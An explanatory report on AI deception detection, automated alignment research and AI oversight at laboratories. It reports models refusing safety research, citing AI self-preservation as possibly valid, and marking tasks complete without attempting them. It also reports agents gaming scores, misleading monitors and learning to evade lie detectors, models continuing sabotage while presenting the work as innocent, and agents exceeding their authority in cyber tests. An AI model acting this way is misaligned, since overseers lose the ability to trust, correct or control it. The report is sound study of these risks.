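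Smith, Chughtai and Nanda want detectors for planned deception, but many experiments may have produced something closer to a learned habit. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries about some people. The same doubt applies to the models in Liars' Bench that answer wrongly after a man's name.

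Models may also treat a test prompt as role-play. In MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene in which it snapped to attention, hid its racing pulse and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, although novelists write such scenes without deceiving anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real users.

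In another case, a user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus and says that the right answer will help build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer, but it often went on to explain that it was deliberately trying to frustrate the user's plan. When it did, the wrong answer is hard to count as a well-intentioned lie, because someone who wanted the user to believe it wouldn't have given that explanation.

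A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and his co-authors told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company, and it kept claiming to be Qwen even when they told it to stop role-playing. The same instruction nearly always made Gemini drop its MASK characters, and it also worked when they had told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that Gemini had probably come to believe the prompt. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a detector would have been right not to flag it. A researcher who compared the statement with Gemini's usual answer would have wrongly counted this as a missed lie.

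### Five ways around the problem

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways to avoid these difficulties. The simplest, which Liars' Bench uses, is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of why it made them. Such a lie detector could be useful even against an AI that deceives people without saying anything false, because people could ask it follow-up questions and run the detector on its answers. But researchers still need to know what the model believes. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger may know that they are wrong, or the training may have changed which answers it thinks are right.

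Researchers can sometimes read a model's intention in its written reasoning. If a model writes that it will hide a trade from its boss, they can label it deceptive with little doubt. But if they label only these cases as deceptive, they can't tell whether the detector has found deception or just words about deception. They would also label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention. This mislabeling matters little with current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, but it may matter more with later ones.

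A third approach is to give the model a known belief by training it on invented documents, and then train it to lie about that belief. Training on the documents doesn't always instill the belief, especially if it is implausible. Researchers therefore have to check whether the model holds the belief, which is harder once they have trained the model to deny it. The model might still reveal a hidden belief through its behaviour. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice.

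A fourth approach is to study what models do in realistic tasks, where their actions can contradict their words. A coding assistant that rewrites a failing test and then reports that its program works gives better evidence of its beliefs than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But realistic tasks also allow a greater number of innocent explanations for such behavior, such as unclear instructions.

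Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and his co-authors don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could show it without some clear cases of strategic deception to test the detector on.

Even with correct labels, a good detector may not be possible. A chess program may often attack two pieces at once without any part that represents this tactic, because it chooses each move through a new search. If deception in a model works similarly, there may be no common pattern for a probe to find.

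### Better examples or a proof?

A proof of honesty would depend on experiments to establish which activity in the network counts as a belief, and the experiments with Gemini show how hard that is. A supporter of proof might argue that researchers shouldn't rely on tests of detectors if they can't score them, but a proof would have the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend better experiments and think the difficulties can be overcome.

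One of their proposals tests a lie detector without anyone having to label lies. Two copies of a model play a game in which lying helps, so each should win about half the time. The researchers then give one player the detector. If that player then wins 60% of its games, the detector must be giving it useful information.

Researchers who test a deception detector by giving it to a player in a game would need to make sure that it detects lies. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the enemy side and lie much more than everyone else, so a detector might just recognise who is a werewolf. That would help the player win but wouldn't help anyone check a research report. Testing the detector on several games would reduce this risk. Current models may also need to write down their reasoning to lie well, and a player who could read that reasoning wouldn't need a detector.

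Games like this would make a good score stronger evidence that a detector works, but they wouldn't show that it works on a more capable AI or on one that recognises it is only playing a game.

### Training a model against a detector

If a detector works reasonably well, developers may want to use it to train models to be honest. The risk is that a model learns to evade the detector instead. Cundy and Gleave tested which of these happens.

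The study considers a hypothetical company that trains a model on reviewers' preferences. A cheap reviewer can't recognise most lies and tends to prefer them, since a false claim to have solved a problem sounds better than an admission of failure. An expert reviewer recognises and rejects lies, but is expensive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy said that checking one long coding transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. The company therefore sends an answer to the expert only if the deception detector flags it.

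The experiment used a simple formula in place of both reviewers. The formula ranked a lie above the truth about 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, and about 12% of the time when the detector caught it. The model therefore got the highest reward for lies that the detector missed.

Some models became honest and others learned to evade the detector. Three conditions mattered most:

- **How many lies the detector caught.** When it caught more than about 90%, the models usually became honest. When it caught less than about 70%, more than 85% of their answers could be deceptive, and nearly all of these got past the detector.
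- **How much the model could experiment.** Models that tried out their own answers during training were more likely to discover lies that worked. Those that learned only from answers already written stayed below 25% deceptive at realistic detection rates.
- **How far the model could change.** Training that kept a model close to an earlier, more honest version of itself made evasion less likely.

Many of the evasive models' lies scored just below the threshold but well above typical honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but also caused more false alarms.

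Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters to test whether larger models would get better at exploiting the detector's mistakes. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to a still substantial 14% in the largest.

In one lie that the detector missed, the model is advising an activist on a protest against a company and has information that her personal data has leaked to that company. When she asks how the preparations are going, its answer covers police patrols and counter-protesters but omits the leak. The detector scored this answer 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 it gave a truthful answer that disclosed the leak.

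These experiments were easier than real training in several ways. The models had learned to be fairly honest before the experiments began. Every comparison paired one truthful answer with one deceptive answer, and the conversation contained all the information needed to spot the lie. Neither study tested models that reason at length before they answer. Developers would also need a detector that catches at least 90% of their own model's lies, and the transfer results suggest they can't assume this without checking.

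FAR.AI's Deception Team is fairly optimistic that probes will keep working in ordinary training. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the team argues that a model can't easily change its internal representations to fool a probe, because it needs them for other work. Changing its wording is much easier. The argument is plausible if the detector has found a representation the model needs, but not if it has only learned to recognize a particular setting.

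### Choosing models instead of training them

Developers can also use a detector without training against it. This idea came up in the discussion of Clymer's plan, in reply to the commenter who feared that training would only teach a scheming AI to hide.

Another proposal is to use the detector for validation, not training. If it detects scheming in a model, the developers discard that model and train a new one in a different way. Training never adjusts the model to lower the detector's score, so the model has much less opportunity to learn how to fool it.

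Suppose half of all training methods produce a schemer, and a detector misses 20% of schemers but never flags an honest model. If developers pick methods at random until a model passes, the chance that this model is a schemer is one in six, no matter how many they rejected first. If they instead train every model until it passes, and the training only teaches schemers to hide from the detector, the chance that a given model is a schemer stays at one in two.

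One participant objected that repeated selection also favours models that fool the detector, but more slowly, much as evolution finds solutions more slowly than direct design. The person who had suggested validation replied that the same is true throughout machine learning. Developers could in principle adjust an image classifier until it had memorised the test images, but this would take an impractically large number of attempts. The same person added that if developers tried training ideas at random, the selection might not weaken the detector at all. That fits the example above, in which the detector misses 20% of schemers however long the search goes on. But real developers don't choose at random, because they look at what passed last time and try something similar.

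Validation also helps much less if nearly every method produces a schemer. If 99% of methods do, a model that passes the same detector still has about a 95% chance of being a schemer. The commenter who raised the problem said he would be very surprised if the first capable model in Clymer's plan weren't scheming, so he had good reason to doubt that discarding models would be enough.

Clymer proposed training against one detector and keeping a second to check whether the scheming was gone. Cundy and Gleave recommend a similar check. The commenter replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the scheming or only the signal, and would have to worry constantly about fooling themselves. A second detector helps with this, but less if it misses the same things as the first.

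### After the alarm

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would respond well even to a working detector. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they imagine alarms that go off for a fraction of an AI's deceptive thoughts. They ask whether everyone would then stop, or engineers would retrain the AI until the alarms went quiet.

They expect retraining to fail because it can punish deceptive thoughts without changing what makes them useful. If an AI wants something different from what its operators want, it would get more of it by working against them, and an AI that is good at noticing opportunities will notice this one. Operators also can't learn from an alarm how to build an AI with better goals. They conclude that people should stop trying to build such systems for now.

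The FAR.AI experiments give some reason to doubt that retraining always teaches a model to hide its deception, since training with an accurate detector often produced honest models. But those models were answering questions about facts they had been given, and showed no sign of long-term goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing an AI that has such goals and is capable enough to pursue them.

Their question about whether everyone would stop is partly about money and competition, which no detector can change, and partly about evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that developers will need good reason to trust a detector before they do anything as costly as pausing a release because of it. With the detector in the base-rate example, anyone who wanted to carry on could truthfully say that ten out of eleven alarms are false.

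## Trials and laboratory use of AI systems in safety research

AI agents can already find better ways of training bad behaviour out of small language models, provided someone has first built a test for that behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a trial of this that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Teams of agents worked on ten kinds of failure and chose their own methods.

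### Ten failures that people can measure

All ten failures already had public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A score fixed in advance determined whether a method worked, which avoided the usual objection to automated alignment research, that people are bad at judging the results. For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the questions, and their instructions did not mention a further test.

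| Failure | What the model does wrong | Test hidden from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Conversations in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | An unfamiliar family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material that it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
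| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions for a needless advantage | Text games that the agents had not used |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes about them | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
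| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Text games in which points conflict with ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

The agents tried to improve models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Chen and colleagues chose models that scored low enough on these tests to leave plenty of room for improvement.

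### How the agents worked

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared guide to existing methods, with a recipe for reproducing each one.
2. Each research agent reads the guide and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few methods that it might try.
3. It writes a short paper about its first choice, covering the reasons for it, the training data and the settings. The system locks the paper before anyone knows the result, so the agent can't change its reasons afterwards.
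4. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate program tests the trained model. The score and the code go to a shared forum, where the other agents can build on them.
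7. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

A team stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if its scores levelled off. Over all the runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

Most of these methods were variations on known ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from 2023. Two extra agents could only try methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough. These two agents scored at least as well as the other agents on the visible benchmarks. In later conversations with an AI tester, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

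### What the scores measured

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven, and zero if any benchmark doesn't improve at all. For example, fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 have an ordinary average of 0.36 but a geometric mean of only 0.27.

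On the hidden tests, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to larger models, including a model 4.5 times larger in the case of deception. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The best evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents a situation, talks to the model, and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues used the hidden tests to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, but they didn't use Petri to choose anything in these runs. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the tester and the judge.)

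The deception result covers only lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a hidden test with the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks. They regard lying on instruction as a different problem, and a fix for one may not fix the other. Deception detectors similarly struggle with kinds of lie they weren't trained on. All three visible deception benchmarks came from MASK, whose prompts can lead a model to play a role, so a model might score better merely because it stopped role-playing.

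A method could also win by making the model less useful. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues tested each model's general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions, and rejected methods that did clear damage. This check was fairly weak. It "rules out a collapse", as Chen and colleagues put it, but the tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The methods therefore passed even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including the one trained against deception.

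### Against 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

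This result is less impressive than it sounds because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans submitted ideas and never learned how they scored. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. An agent whose method failed that check could adjust the method and try again the same morning.

The agents also benefited from having many attempts. Their result for each failure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good but random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues mention this bias and say that they don't treat the results as a direct comparison. A fairer trial would give the human researchers the same 48 hours, graphics processors and leaderboard.

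They also ran 30 new searches that each started from one of the human ideas and compared them with 30 that started without one. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests these agents don't need a person to tell them where to start on a problem like this. But the agents in both groups had already read the human literature in the librarians' guide, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

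### Thirty-nine cheats

After the runs, an AI monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. (Some did more than one of these.)

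None of the cheats became the reported method for a failure, and only one, a lucky repeat, reached the top three on its leaderboard. But the 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor found. The researcher and the final reviewer were the same model, so they may share blind spots. In several cases, the evidence was that the agent plainly stated its intentions in its written reasoning, which a more careful agent might not do. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

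They name two other ways this approach could fail. The first is that some dangerous behaviour has no benchmark, and so no score for agents to improve, either because it is new or because it was too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI from those of earlier generations, which might work for failures that develop gradually.

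The second is that alignment research may fall behind. A method that takes 30 minutes to test allows hundreds of attempts, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If capabilities remain quick to test and alignment becomes slow, automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Leike had a similar worry about his minimal system in 2022.

Anthropic's blog first published the study under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized". Its text is also more cautious. It says that the winning methods "largely" preserve general capability, a qualifier missing from the first version. It also replaces a contrast between an objective benchmark and a fallible human judge with only the statement that the tests were fixed in advance.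 These changes are improvements, since people chose the benchmarks and can make poor choices.

### Training a successor

In most of the trial, a strong AI trained much weaker ones. Developers will eventually care about the reverse case, where a weaker AI trains a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some but not most of Anthropic's usual training in good behaviour. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not invent new training methods.

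In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is striking because the recipes developers publish usually have hundreds of times as many examples. But here the agent used Petri to choose its solutions, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic also says that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a real model would normally go through.

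### A weak teacher and a strong student

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, a problem closer to the centre of alignment research. A small model took the place of the people. It labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the agents have to train a larger model on those labels so that it performs better than the small one.

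The score is called "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from perfect labels. If the strong model reaches 70% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used a probe to look for a "truth direction" in the strong model's activations, then gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. So agents can already do some of the work of building a deception detector.

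It is less clear how useful these methods are outside the test. The agents developed them on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set it up badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to find them.

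The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. They also found shortcuts. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often right, so an agent could get good results without using the weak teacher. In the programming data, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. Wen and colleagues had already tried to remove such patterns. They found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only if the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

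Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role left to a human in the study (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). Giving each of the nine agents a different direction helped a great deal, because agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few ideas. The August trial found no such benefit. Its agents were newer and started with a guide to the literature, and either difference might explain the result.

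Clark's description leaves out the people who chose the problem, built the datasets, looked for loopholes in them and decided what would count as success. Wen and colleagues think this kind of work is becoming the main bottleneck, and they had no score for it. An agent can find out within hours whether a new training method raises a benchmark result, but it can't use a leaderboard to check whether the benchmark measures honesty, or whether good behaviour in a small model is evidence about a much more capable one. Success in these trials is therefore little evidence of how well agents would do conceptual research. Wen and colleagues hope that a general method for learning from a weak supervisor would also help people supervise work they can't score, though people would still have to judge whether the method had worked there.

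### Would an AI sabotage the research?

These trials mostly measured ability. A capable AI system could still do bad research on purpose, for example if the research was meant to change its own goals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. Another AI played the user and produced the results of the commands that the assistant ran. The researchers varied four things:

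- **The purpose of the research.** It might be to make a model less inclined to protect itself, or just to make it better at mathematics.
- **The task.** The assistant might write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitor.
- **The model under study.** It could be the assistant itself or a different model.
- **The supervision.** The assistant either worked with a user or finished the job alone.

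In one combination, the assistant writes training examples meant to make its own model less inclined to protect itself. It could sabotage the work by writing examples that look reasonable but teach the model very little.

An AI grader flagged a small number of cases as sabotage. Human reviewers read a sample of them and judged them all to be false alarms, usually because the assistant had a reasonable excuse for a poor choice. This is encouraging, but a good saboteur would also offer a reasonable excuse, and Souly and colleagues say they can't completely rule that out. The result is weaker for GPT-5, because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

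In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Some of their replies said that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid, or that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without proper human approval. When working alone, they often marked the task as complete without attempting it, though a few reminders sometimes got them to attempt it. Outside the tests, one of the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to tidy up the formatting of some scenario descriptions for the study, and it refused because the research involved deception.

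Refusal does less damage than hidden sabotage, since the researcher knows the work isn't done. But it still gives the AI some control over which research takes place. If a laboratory relied on AI for most of its work, and the AI consistently refused to study how to make models less autonomous, the laboratory would neglect that subject without anyone having decided to.

Refusals had almost disappeared from the newest models by April 2026. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four later Claude models on 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage. The scenarios weren't a random sample of real research tasks. If they had been, one clean run of each would have put the rate of sabotage below about 1%, by the 3/n rule. All the models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

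The follow-up added a different kind of test, in which the assistant takes over a job that another AI has begun to sabotage. The assistant can point out the problem or carry on.

| Model | Cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued a task whose history included reasoning about sabotage, its visible work didn't match its private reasoning 65% of the time, meaning that it often reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as innocent. The mismatch rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8%. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

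A model that continues somebody else's sabotage wouldn't necessarily start its own. It may be following the style of the earlier work, as language models tend to do. But in a laboratory where agents take over one another's work, a model could easily inherit sabotaged work and continue the sabotage, and a single saboteur would then do more damage than it could alone.

The absence of sabotage in these tests is good evidence that current models don't often attempt it in situations like these, but much weaker evidence about a model that waits until it is confident nobody will notice. Laboratories also can't count on catching such a model by reading its work, because Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors couldn't reliably tell sabotaged safety research from honest research.

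### How much of the work AI does

Laboratories are handing research over to AI systems before these questions are settled. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects what the companies have published about this.

Anthropic uses a scale from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where it works with full autonomy. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by doing most of the job from a person's general request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the work it measured was at level 5.

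Claude may therefore "lead" a project that a person chose, corrected several times and then approved. The figures also come from the company itself and cover AI research in general, most of which may be unrelated to safety. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR carried out the most extensive outside assessment so far, but most of its decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway.

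OpenAI instead measures how much work its agents do. In November 2026, it reported that they did 5.7 workdays of work for every workday of a human researcher. This figure doesn't account for results, so four days an agent spends on a dead end count as much as four days that lead to a discovery.

People at both companies still set the general direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they are under strong pressure to give up some of that control. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human to respond, so without the waiting a session would take about a fifth of the time. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps limit a laboratory's speed, and a competitor that removes them will move faster.

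### How much of it people check

Most checking of AI transcripts is already automatic. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, which means people read at most about one in a million.

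A low share is acceptable as long as the right 50 flags reach reviewers, since most of the work is presumably harmless and people couldn't read it all anyway. Suppose one transcript in a million contains sabotage and the monitors flag 90% of those. The 100,000 flags would then include 45 to 90 real cases, and reviewers who read 50 flags at random would have less than a 5% chance of seeing any of them in a given week. In practice, AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, which should greatly improve the odds. But Anthropic says it hasn't extensively tested the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

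Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole process with planted flaws, much as airport security shows fake weapons on X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. A laboratory could hide a dangerous change in some of its agents' code and count how often it gets past both the monitors and the people. The miss rate for the laboratory's actual safeguards would be more useful to know than the share of code that AI wrote, though it would cover only the flaws that somebody thought to plant.

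Even a small rate of sabotage matters because AI systems do so much work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. A sabotage rate of 1%, which the UK AISI scenarios could barely have ruled out, would mean about 300 of those agents were sabotaging their work.

### Failures in testing and in use

Several incidents in 2026 show how laboratories found out their agents were misbehaving. Most of these agents weren't doing alignment research, but an agent that runs safety experiments needs much of the same access to code, computers and other agents.

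OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. When a limited number of people inside the company began using it, it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI stopped access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then let some people use the model again. This is roughly how gradual deployment should work, since OpenAI found the failures while few people depended on the model.

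In other cases, the harm happened during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI later said that the attack was driven mainly by an unreleased research model, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The most informative tests can also be the most dangerous, because evaluators often have to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do.

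UK AISI also had an incident during a cybersecurity test on 28 July. The agent sometimes went beyond its task even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the problem properly, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute said active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour, and that it would look to introduce such monitoring in future tests.

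In September, one of OpenAI's agents found a way to contact a chatbot outside its restricted environment. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run was not stopped for another two and a half hours. Even a detector that works almost perfectly can leave an agent plenty of time to do harm if nobody is ready to act on the alarm.

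A serious incident could also raise more flags than people can handle. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that raises 5,000, which people would need almost two years to read at the normal rate of 50 a week. A company would work faster in an emergency, but it might be tempted to let AI systems deal with the backlog.

These incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their authority and that monitoring can catch them quickly. They don't establish how often agents do so unnoticed, or whether any of the agents involved was scheming. Tests may not show whether an agent is scheming either. Pistillo and colleagues say that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had trained to be misaligned.

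### Decisions that people keep

The remaining safeguard is that a person has to approve the most important steps, which helps only if that person could realistically say no. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the figure suggests that whoever prepares the options has a lot of influence over the decision.

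In safety research, one AI could run the experiments, another could review them, and a third could summarise the reviews in two pages, which a manager reads before agreeing to train the next model. The manager formally makes the decision, but if all three AIs share a mistake, the manager can't detect it from the summary.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of decisions they will never leave to AI, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or weakening the oversight of agents. They also suggest occasionally sending the people who make those decisions a flawed proposal to see whether they reject it. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as its agents take on more research, but it hasn't yet said which.
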